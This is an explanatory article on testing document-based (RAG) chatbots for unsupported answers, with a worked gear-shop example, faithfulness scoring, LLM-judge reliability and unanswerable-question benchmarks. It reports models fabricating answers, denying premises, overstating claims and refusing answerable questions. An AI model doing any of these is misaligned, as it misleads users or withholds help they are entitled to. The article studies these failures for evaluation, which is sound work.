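# Testing whether document-based chatbots make up answers their sources do not contain

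## How a chatbot that answers from documents can answer without them

A retrieval-grounded chatbot answers questions from a fixed set of documents, such as a company's help pages or a government's policy pages. It combines a search engine with a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently. The search engine finds passages that resemble the user's question, and the language model writes a reply from them. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and call the set of documents the knowledge base.

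Organisations choose this design because a language model alone has no access to their private or recent documents and sometimes invents facts. The documents can help with both problems, but only where they contain the answer. Users cannot know what the documents contain, so someone will eventually ask an out-of-knowledge-base question, which is one that falls within the chatbot's subject but that the documents do not answer. Buyers, auditors and researchers test how the chatbot responds to such questions because a made-up reply can look exactly like a sound one.

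### One question, step by step

An invented outdoor gear shop has a chatbot whose knowledge base contains the product pages and a returns policy. The policy gives customers 30 days to return unworn clothing and, under the heading "Camping", 14 days to return a sleeping bag in sealed packaging. It doesn't mention tents, although the shop sells them. Staff at the till accept tent returns for 30 days, but nobody has ever written this down. A customer asks the chatbot, "How long do I have to return a tent?"

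Well before the customer arrives, the software cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for official guidance, had a knowledge base of about 100,000 pages in roughly 700,000 chunks, according to the tool's official record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The Service splits pages into sections and keeps the headings attached (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Other systems cut by length. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of a word), with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring chunks.

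Splitting a document into chunks at the wrong place can cause an error by itself. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical pipeline and collected its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In one case, the split fell just after the sentence that named a travel company's new online booking platform. The next chunk began with "this user-friendly platform", and the chatbot replied that the documents did not specify which platform it was.

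When the question comes in, the software searches the chunks, often in two ways. Keyword search scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, and usually gives rare words like "tent" more weight than common ones. Embedding search works on meaning. A separate model turns every chunk into a long list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the question and compares the lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

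similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the question's list and c the chunk's. A value of 1 means that the two lists point the same way.

OpenAI's guide compares keyword and meaning scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, so it scores 0% on keywords, but it scores 65% on meaning. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on meaning. Hybrid systems merge the keyword and meaning rankings, and many then apply a reranker, another model that reorders the top chunks by how well they match the question.

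The software keeps the top few chunks. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark built on the wiki of the video game Minecraft, used five; OpenAI's guide allows up to ten by default. The software then pastes these chunks, the customer's question and an instruction into the prompt, which is the text the language model receives. The shop's instruction might read: "Answer only from these passages. If they do not contain the answer, say so." The Government Digital Service goes further and asks its model to ignore its training data.

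The model then writes the reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. The instruction is part of the prompt, so it makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but nothing at this step checks that a word came from a passage. An operator who wants such a check has to add it separately.

### Why the search nearly always returns something

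In most systems, the search for a tent rule can't come back empty, so the chatbot gets no empty result that would make it stop. Some chunk is always nearest to the query, however far away it is. Microsoft's documentation on vector search, another name for embedding search, explains that a query for the k nearest chunks returns k chunks, if that many exist, even when some are a poor match. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the page.

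Operators can set a minimum score, below which the software discards a chunk. OpenAI offers this setting, and its guide warns that a high value may exclude useful chunks. In an older OpenAI product, scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, the default minimum was zero, according to OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* page. A cut-off would get rid of the moon cake. It would help much less with the tent, because the sleeping-bag rule is about returning camping gear and will probably score well. The clothing rule is also about return periods, and the tent's product page is about tents, so the model receives three relevant passages, none of which gives the return period for a tent.

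When the documents don't contain an answer, the chatbot normally still retrieves text related to the question. In *DeclineCraft*, each of the 300 unanswerable questions opened with a short scene drawn from the game's documentation, then asked about something the documentation did not cover. For 71.3% of the questions, at least one of the five retrieved chunks was a source for the scene. That chunk matched the familiar part of the question but did not contain the answer.

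### Relevant passages and sufficient passages

A passage is relevant if it is about the same thing as the question, but a passage or set of passages is sufficient only if it contains what a reader needs to answer the question. Search engines measure something close to relevance. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026), a study of search over tables, calls the difference between relevance and sufficiency the "semantic-answerability gap".

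*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that much later work uses. A question Q and a context C, meaning the retrieved text, have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. A tester can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so they can judge the tent question by reading three passages. Sufficient context can also be wrong. If the shop's policy page is out of date, the passage on sleeping bags is still sufficient, and the chatbot will repeat an old rule.

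The definition is also strict about inference. Knowing from the text that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further line about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

Chen and colleagues describe how retrieved text falls short in practice. Sometimes it covers only part of a question, or stays on topic but doesn't contain the answer, as in the tent example. Sometimes the answer is spread over several passages that are sufficient only together, so checking them one at a time gives the wrong result.

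### How the gap gets filled

The most familiar source of an unsupported answer is parametric knowledge, what the language model learned in training and can state without any document. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measure this by asking the model the question several times with no passages and counting the fact as parametric knowledge if the share of correct answers passes a set threshold. A model trained on thousands of shops' returns pages will have learned that 30 days is a common period, so it is likely to write "30 days" after "You can return a tent within".

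*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025), a project of Singapore's government technology agency, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 331 questions about Singapore government policy without giving it any documents. Although the prompt told the model to indicate when it found no relevant information, it declined to answer just 1.8% of the time. Only 24% of the answers it gave were even partly correct.

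A second source of made-up answers is a related fact that the model wrongly applies to the question. The chatbot answers "14 days" for a tent because the sleeping-bag rule is listed under "Camping" and a tent is camping gear. Leung and colleagues recorded real cases of this. When asked which stock exchange a retailer traded on, their system answered the New York Stock Exchange because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, although the documents did not contain the answer.

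The best evidence that near-misses cause guessing comes from Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*. They gave language models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "not enough information" among the options. Some pages named only the broad family of the disease, such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Others named neither the disease nor its family. Compared with having no page, a page that named neither raised the rate of declining by an average of 28.5 percentage points across three models. A page that named the family raised it by 13.8 points less, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Because the two groups of questions might have differed in other ways, the researchers also edited pages that did contain the answer. Replacing the exact disease with its family lowered the rate of declining by 17.4 points compared with deleting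 the sentence that named the disease. The three models were small, but a larger one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) behaved much the same. This suggests that the shop's chatbot is more likely to guess when it is given a sleeping-bag rule than when it is given a page about opening hours.

The third source is a dropped qualifier. The policy allows 30 days for returning unworn clothing. A reply that "items can be returned within 30 days" omits the word "clothing" and so appears to cover tents. This is hard to spot because most of the sentence is in the policy. Dropping a qualifier also spoils answers that the documents do contain. A customer who is told that sleeping bags can be returned within 14 days, but not that the packaging must stay sealed, may open it and lose the right to return the bag. Omission seems to be a common kind of error in live use. In *5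 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), the Government Digital Service reported 90% accuracy and noted that inaccurate answers often covered only some aspects of the question.

### Four replies about a tent

If the chatbot replies that the returns policy gives no period for tents and suggests asking the shop, it is abstaining. It would still be abstaining if it also gave the sleeping-bag rule and labelled it as a rule for sleeping bags.

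Suppose the chatbot instead replies that tents have no return period and cannot be returned. This is a premise denial, a reply that treats something as non-existent when the sources only fail to mention it. It sounds as cautious as an abstention, but the customer wrongly believes the tent cannot be returned and keeps one they don't want. Leung and colleagues found that their system made this error about a company's finances. The documents contained nothing about fundraising in December 2018, but the system replied that the company had raised no funds that month.

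A reply of 14 days is a fabrication, meaning an unsupported answer that is false or invented. A reply of 30 days happens to be true, but the knowledge base doesn't support it either, and the same faults could have produced both answers.

*DeclineCraft* reports such replies to a question about how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides. The correct answer is 4, but the game's wiki documented the item only after the period covered by the benchmark's documents. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8, but it had no documents at the time. When given them, it abstained.

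Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context did not contain enough information to answer. Knowledge from training explains much of this, but some of the questions were yes-or-no, where a guess is right half the time. A tester who checks only whether answers are correct will therefore pass many that did not come from the documents.

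### The table of outcomes

Two facts about any exchange sort these cases: whether the knowledge base holds the answer, and whether the chatbot gave one.

| | Chatbot answers | Chatbot declines |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base holds the answer | Supported answer, if it matches the documents | Over-refusal |
| Knowledge base does not hold the answer | Unsupported answer, whether true or false | Abstention |

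Premise denials should count as unsupported answers because they make a claim that the documents do not back. When Thakur and colleagues reclassified them as abstentions, their findings about search still held, but their findings about newer models and about step-by-step reasoning changed.

Tests need to count both unsupported answers and needless refusals, because a chatbot that declined every question would score perfectly when the passages lack the answer but would be useless to a shop. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient ones. Phi-4 answered the fewest questions with insufficient passages, but it also refused 18.3% of those with sufficient ones. All 12 models were small or mid-sized,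 so these rates are weak evidence about the best commercial systems.

The rows refer to the knowledge base, but the model sees only the text that the search retrieves. In *DeclineCraft*, the search retrieved the right chunk for 91.0% of the answerable questions. For the other 9.0%, a model that declined might have responded properly to the text it was given, even though the customer still received an over-refusal.

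People who test these systems disagree about how to judge the true but unsupported "30 days" in the table. One view is that testers should check each answer against the retrieved text, as the Government Digital Service does when it measures "groundedness", and should mark this one down because no passage supports it. Foo and colleagues take a second approach. They ask questions that the documents cannot answer and count anything other than an abstention as a failure, since nobody knows the limits of a model's parametric knowledge. A third approach is to judge replies by their usefulness and truth. This fits the ideal of Joren and colleagues, in which a model answers correctly whenever the passages and its own knowledge together suffice, and abstains when they do not.

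## The case for checking each answer against the retrieved text

Many testers check whether the retrieved passages support a chatbot's reply. They would fail the gear shop's answer of 30 days for a tent, even though it is true, because the retrieved passages do not support it.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, set out a method for this check that later tools still follow. Their main argument is that marking answers against a key requires someone to write the key, and the teams who build these chatbots usually don't have one. Checking for support needs only the question, the passages and the reply, all of which the system has when it answers. An operator can therefore run the check on live traffic, including questions that no tester thought to ask, and hold back a reply that fails. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-grounded chatbots, offers its own hallucination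 detector as a service that customers' programs can call ("hallucination" is the field's broad word for made-up or unsupported output). Checking claim by claim also shows a reviewer which sentence lacks support.

Es and colleagues want the retrieved text to justify the answer, especially in fields such as law, where information keeps changing. If a shop's chatbot answers "30 days" without a source and happens to be right, the shop has no document to correct when the rule changes.

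Support checks also catch errors on questions that the documents do answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues report that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory information even when given relevant text. A test with only unanswerable questions would miss these errors.

### From a reply to a score

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot, "How long do I have to return a sleeping bag and a tent?" It replies, "You can return the sleeping bag within 14 days, in sealed packaging. Unworn clothing has a 30-day limit. You can return the tent within 14 days too."

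In RAGAS, a toolkit by Es and colleagues, a language model first splits the reply into short claims, at least one from each sentence. The model then receives a second prompt containing the retrieved passages and the claims. For each claim, it gives a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the passages support it.

| Claim | What the passages contain | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the sleeping bag within 14 days | A 14-day limit for sleeping bags | Yes |
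| The sleeping bag must be in sealed packaging | The same rule, which requires sealed packaging | Yes |
| Unworn clothing has a 30-day limit | A 30-day limit for unworn clothing | Yes |
| The customer can return the tent within 14 days | Nothing about returning tents | No |

The faithfulness score, F, is the share of claims that the passages support:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of claims and |V| is the number that passed. Three of the four passed, so F = 3/4 = 0.75.

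The score depends on how the software splits the reply into claims. If it treats the 14 days and the sealed packaging as one claim, the same reply scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the chatbot adds two true remarks from the tent's product page, the original four claims become six and the score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, although the customer still gets an invented rule for the tent. Testers usually learn more from the list of failed claims than from the average.

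Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, for both steps. A language model that grades another system's output is called an LLM judge. For the second step, a tester can instead use an entailment model, which is usually much smaller and trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. Vectara's detector, HHEM, does a similar job on whole summaries, giving each a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Other detectors read signals inside the language model. *LUMINA*, for example, estimates how strongly an answer draws on the passages and how strongly it draws on the model's own knowledge.

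A reply could score a perfect 1 by listing facts that don't help the customer, so RAGAS also measures answer relevance. A language model writes several questions that the reply would answer, and the software averages their cosine similarity to the customer's question. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R, uses both scores and adds two scores for the retrieved passages to help developers tell a bad search from a bad reply.

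To test RAGAS, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events too recent for the model's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page, then answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. People decided which answer was more faithful to the page. RAGAS picked the same answer 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10. The test was fairly easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that had never read about the event. It is harder to spot one invented sentence in an otherwise sound answer.

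### What the public benchmarks measure

To test a detector, developers need answers that people have already checked. Many use RAGTruth, a 2024 dataset in which human annotators marked the exact words that contradicted the source text or had no basis in it. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the dataset as covering question answering, news summaries and text written from structured data. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the question-answering part contains 5,767 responses from six models. The share of responses with at least one marked error ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, both now old models.

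Even human annotators can miss many hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of passages marked as hallucinations from 86 to 865, though the increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as oversights. Wizwand's table of published results on the fuller labels, *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, lists Vectara's detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall. Every answer it flagged contained an error, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the answers that had one. RT4CHART, the method proposed in *Retromorphic Testing*, caught 71.8% but also flagged some answers without errors. A low hallucination rate from a cautious detector may therefore be well below the true rate.

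Vectara's public leaderboard reports the share of each model's summaries that HHEM flags. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, which cover subjects from sport to medicine and are up to 32,000 tokens long. When Vectara launched the current version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. General ability is evidently a poor guide to this score. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate but publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, so readers can see whether a model avoided errors by declining hard articles.

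Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests models on long answers, not only summaries. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and a system instruction to use only that document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts for the second version but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A judge fails the whole response if one claim lacks support, so the reply about the sleeping bag and the tent would get no credit for its three supported claims. The judges also fail responses that are too vague to help, such as a summary of a wind energy report that mentions only "some challenges". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score in December 2025, at 74.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

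These scores don't measure how a model would handle a tent question that the policy doesn't cover. Vectara asks for a summary of a text, and the text contains what the summary needs. FACTS uses requests that the document can answer. Es and colleagues told ChatGPT that each question "should be fully answered from the given context". A model could do well on all three and still invent a rule when the passages contain none.

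A tester still has to open each cited passage and check that it supports the answer. The shop's chatbot could answer "14 days" for a tent and link to the returns policy, where the 14-day rule is for sleeping bags. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, lists measures for this, including citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and citation recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation.

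A faithful answer can still repeat an outdated rule, and the score does not account for passages the search missed. If the shop had published a tent rule and the search failed to find it, a tester who looked only at the retrieved passages would not know it existed.

### Questions that the documents half answer

Real questions often have several parts, and the documents may cover only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small test of this, with five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. One question is whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the applicant needs and whether a 70% average is enough.

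Mohammadi ran each scenario with six different sets of reference material. Three covered one part each, two covered a pair of parts, and one covered everything. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The material went straight into the prompt without a search step, so a bad search could not cause an error.

Partial packages were meant to lead a model to a conclusion the text does not support. In one case, the material states that a visa applicant pays the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the main visa holder, but it does not state what the surcharge covers. A model can easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

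An LLM judge gave each part of a question its own verdict. If the retrieved text covered that part, the response could be judged a correct answer, an answer with an unsupported claim added, or a needlessly withheld answer. If the text did not cover it, the response could be judged a correctly withheld answer or an unsupported claim. Silence about an uncovered part was acceptable. Refusals on safety or policy grounds had a separate verdict. An unsupported claim counted even if it was hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X", or happened to be true.

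Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model from Meta, five times on each case. The basic prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material, but gave no rule about using it. With this prompt, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material did not cover (140 of 196, leaving out refusals), and Llama did so on 90% (161 of 178). Both also added unsupported claims to about a quarter of the parts the material did cover.

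He then added one instruction, asking the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.71 to 0.00 for Haiku and from 0.90 to 0.06 for Llama. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, but Haiku did not. Most of the gap-filling in this test therefore came from the lack of an instruction, although the test is small and its traps may be milder than those in a real set of documents.

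The errors that survived were mostly strengthened answers, which are more definite than the material supports. A model answered with a flat "No" where the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", which could put off an applicant who would qualify for one of the other programmes. Where the material allowed "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract", a model told the user that they needed explicit consent. The documents do answer these questions, so a support check is a suitable way to find such errors, provided the judge detects the change in strength.

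Mohammadi also ran RAGAS on 20 responses he had labelled by hand. All 20 scored below 1, including the five he had judged clean, and no cut-off score separated the clean responses from the rest. RAGAS had counted anything the material did not state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information". In the gear shop, a chatbot could score zero for correctly admitting that it had no return period for tents.

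He does not call this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. But the score is misleading when the documents have gaps and the chatbot should withhold an answer. His own judge agreed with him on 19 of the 20 responses, while RAGAS agreed with him on 15. The comparison favours his judge somewhat because it used his rubric. Both methods compare a response with the supplied text, so the result is stronger evidence against RAGAS's formula and prompts than against checking for support. A tester can avoid much of the problem by giving statements that information is missing a separate verdict.

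### How far to trust the judge

To check his judge, Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten responses, or 30 parts each, without looking at its verdicts. He reports both the raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of parts on which the two raters gave the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would match by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each verdict. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

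In the first round, he and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (κ = 0.89). Both disagreements concerned an answer with an extra claim attached, a case the rubric did not yet cover. He added a verdict for it, and agreement dropped to 18 of 30 (κ = 0.45). He attributed five of the twelve disagreements to his own mistakes, three to clear misses by the judge and four to borderline wording, for which he then wrote rules. In the third round, on responses to the prompt with the added instruction, agreement was 20 of 30 (κ = 0.52). A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 22 of 30 (κ = 0.61).

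With samples of only 30, agreement on 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Still, the disagreements had a pattern. Both he and the judge could easily tell an answer from a non-answer, but struggled to tell a sound answer from a slightly strengthened one. The first round's figure was high because its rubric didn't require them to make that second distinction.

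He next had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade all the same responses again.

| Measure | Judge | Haiku, basic prompt | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, basic prompt | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | Haiku | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| | Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Unsupported additions to covered parts | Haiku | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
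| | Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| All parts handled correctly | Haiku | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| | Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The instruction has a large effect under both judges, but the difference between the two models appears only under the Haiku judge. On the basic prompt, that judge put Haiku ahead of Llama by 0.10 in parts handled correctly, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Under the Sonnet judge the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08, so the two models were level. Sonnet also found many more strengthened answers than Haiku did. Haiku may have favoured its own responses, but it was also lenient with Llama's, and the data can't distinguish favouritism from general leniency.

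Other evidence suggests that LLM judges often fail to notice when a claim has been made stronger. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether seven LLM judges changed their verdicts after small edits to a text. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They tended to notice when a claim became broader, but largely missed it when a claim became more definite.

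The FACTS judges are also much weaker at finding bad responses than at passing good ones. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that people marked 68 responses as ungrounded, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. GPT-5 also failed 69 of the 252 sound responses. A judge that passed everything would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5. Kappa, which would be zero for such a judge, is about 0.31 for Gemini and 0.32 for GPT-5.

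Changing these judges seems to have shifted scores by more than the gap between many of the models on the leaderboard. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently under the old judges. Cheng and colleagues report 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same prompts and the new judges.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of responses, so the results bear only indirectly on support checks. On MT-Bench, a standard set of such comparisons, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, agreed 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only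 part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if raters agreed a third of the time by chance, as the paper assumes. Much of the rest is probably because the raw figures leave out pairs that people called a tie.

The researchers' other findings don't depend on this calculation. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the responses are objectively right or wrong, so a judge's record on one task is poor evidence of how well it will do on another. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, but it was biased toward one position, picking the response there about 69% of the time even though the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

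Many judges are inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette* (2025), found low agreement between repeated ratings by the same model with the same prompt. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which a judge repeated its verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's output, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, verdicts can change over time. In Mohammadi's earlier runs, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs at that setting, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

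### Several judges and blind human labels

People who use this method reply that a tester can measure a judge's errors and reduce them. Cheng and colleagues average two judges from different companies because models tend to favour their own output. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which guides the judge with human-annotated examples. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. This is more reassuring for a buyer choosing between models than for an operator deciding whether to release a particular reply, because judges can agree on a ranking while missing the same errors.

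How the votes are combined greatly affects accuracy. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel of 14 judges assessing feedback on faulty computer programs. A majority vote reduced the worst error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting any output that at least four judges objected to reduced it to 2.8%. A statistical correction based on human labels reduced it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours.

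The four-vote rule probably worked because LLM judges are often too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that these judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The same rule could do harm where judges are too strict, as RAGAS was with answers that admitted information was missing and GPT-5 was with many sound FACTS responses.

Human labels can show which way a panel errs, if the labeller has not seen the judges' verdicts. Mohammadi recommends reporting agreement for each kind of verdict and repeating the hand check whenever the rubric or a judge changes. The gear shop would therefore label some replies that decline to give a tent rule, which a panel may judge too harshly, and some that strengthen the sleeping-bag rule, which it may judge too leniently.

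## The case for asking questions the documents cannot answer

Suppose the gear shop is choosing between two chatbots and writes 100 test questions from its own help pages. Each chatbot answers 95 of them correctly. If a customer asked about returning a tent, one would reply that the policy gives no return period for tents, and the other would make one up. The shop can't learn about this difference from its test, because the documents answer all 100 questions. Checking whether the documents support each reply doesn't help much either, for the same reason.

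Some testers deliberately write questions the documents cannot answer and score them separately, because ordinary accuracy scores hide made-up answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products with canary questions, whose answers the tester has checked are absent from the documents. It explains that accuracy scores give a lucky guess full credit and give "I don't know" the same zero as a confident fabrication.

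People do ask questions that the documents cannot answer. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that a privacy policy had left unanswered. Of the relevant, clearly worded ones, 95.7% asked for something a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to contain.

The questions are also easy to grade. The tester knows that the right response is to abstain, so nobody has to write an answer key or compare each claim with the passages. An LLM judge only has to decide whether the chatbot declined to answer, which Foo and colleagues call "a much simpler task".

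### From SQuAD 2.0 to negative rejection

The case for asking unanswerable questions is older than today's chatbots. In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test for computers, a program was given a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and had to pick out the words that answered the question. Every question had an answer in its paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pointed out that a program could therefore do well by choosing the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it.

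Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions for SQuAD 2.0 that its paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a decoy of the same type as the answer. One question was "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" Its paragraph mentioned a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentioned the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which was the decoy.

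The best program scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of how well the words in an answer match those in the correct answer. The same type of program had scored 85.8 on the first version. People scored 89.5, and a program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the decoys.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to retrieval-grounded systems in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their benchmark, RGB, includes a test of "negative rejection", which means declining to answer when none of the retrieved passages contains the necessary information. The researchers had ChatGPT write questions from recent news articles, fetched web pages for each question, and separated the passages that contained the answer from those that did not. For this test, they gave the model five passages without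 the answer and told it to decline in a set sentence if the documents were insufficient.

ChatGPT did best of the six models, but it declined to answer only 45% of the English questions and 43% of the Chinese ones. Its rate in Chinese fell to 5% when only the exact refusal sentence counted. One small model was asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics and gave Germany's medal count from 2018.

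These results are for models from 2023. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They again found rejection rates below 50% in every setup, but both models are also old.

RGB is also limited for a buyer because its questions are about the news, and their answers are missing only from the five passages the researchers selected. The gear shop needs questions about its own documents.

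### Hiding one fact at a time

KnowOrNot, a software library by Foo and colleagues, takes any set of text documents and makes questions they cannot answer. It picks a fact from the documents, writes a question about it, and then hides the fact. Statisticians call this kind of procedure leave-one-out.

The software first splits the documents into sentences. A language model then turns each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that make sense alone. From the shop's returns policy, the model might extract that customers have 30 days to return unworn clothing, that they have 14 days to return a sleeping bag, and that the sleeping bag must be in sealed packaging. The model leaves out anything that depends on a picture or a table.

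A language model then writes one question and answer from each fact alone. It might turn the second fact into "How many days does a customer have to return a sleeping bag?" and "14 days".

Next, the software filters out overlapping questions. If two facts both gave the 14-day limit, hiding one would leave the answer available in the other. One filter drops questions whose keywords are too common in the set. Another works through the questions in turn and keeps each one only if its embedding is far enough from those it has already kept. The measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the default minimum is 0.3. The aim is a set in which each answer follows from its own fact and from no other:

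P(Aᵢ | Fᵢ) ≈ 1, and P(Aᵢ | Fⱼ) ≈ 0 for every j ≠ i

Here Fᵢ is a fact, Aᵢ is the answer to its question, and P is the probability of producing that answer given the fact.

To start the test, the software removes the question and answer about sleeping bags, then searches the remaining pairs for the five most similar to the question. The language model receives the question and those five pairs, which might include the 30-day rule for clothing but not the 14-day rule. The software then puts the pair back and removes the next one, until it has removed each pair once.

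Finally, an LLM judge decides whether each reply abstained, and any other reply counts as a failure.

This method replaces the shop's web pages with the list of questions and answers. The missing answer is then more likely to stay missing, because the search cannot retrieve a duplicate that the filter has dropped. But the method doesn't test the shop's own chunks or search engine. The filter can also miss pairs that imply the answer, because it only measures similarity. For example, it might keep a pair stating that clothing gets 16 days longer than sleeping bags, which gives the answer away when combined with the 30-day rule.

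### What GPT-4o did on PolicyBench

The Singapore team tried the method on PolicyBench, the same 331 questions that GPT-4o almost never declined to answer when it had no documents. Of these, 135 cover immigration, 112 the national pension scheme, 29 health insurance and 55 driving theory. The immigration and pension questions came directly from official lists of frequently asked questions, so the team did not use atomic facts for those two sets.

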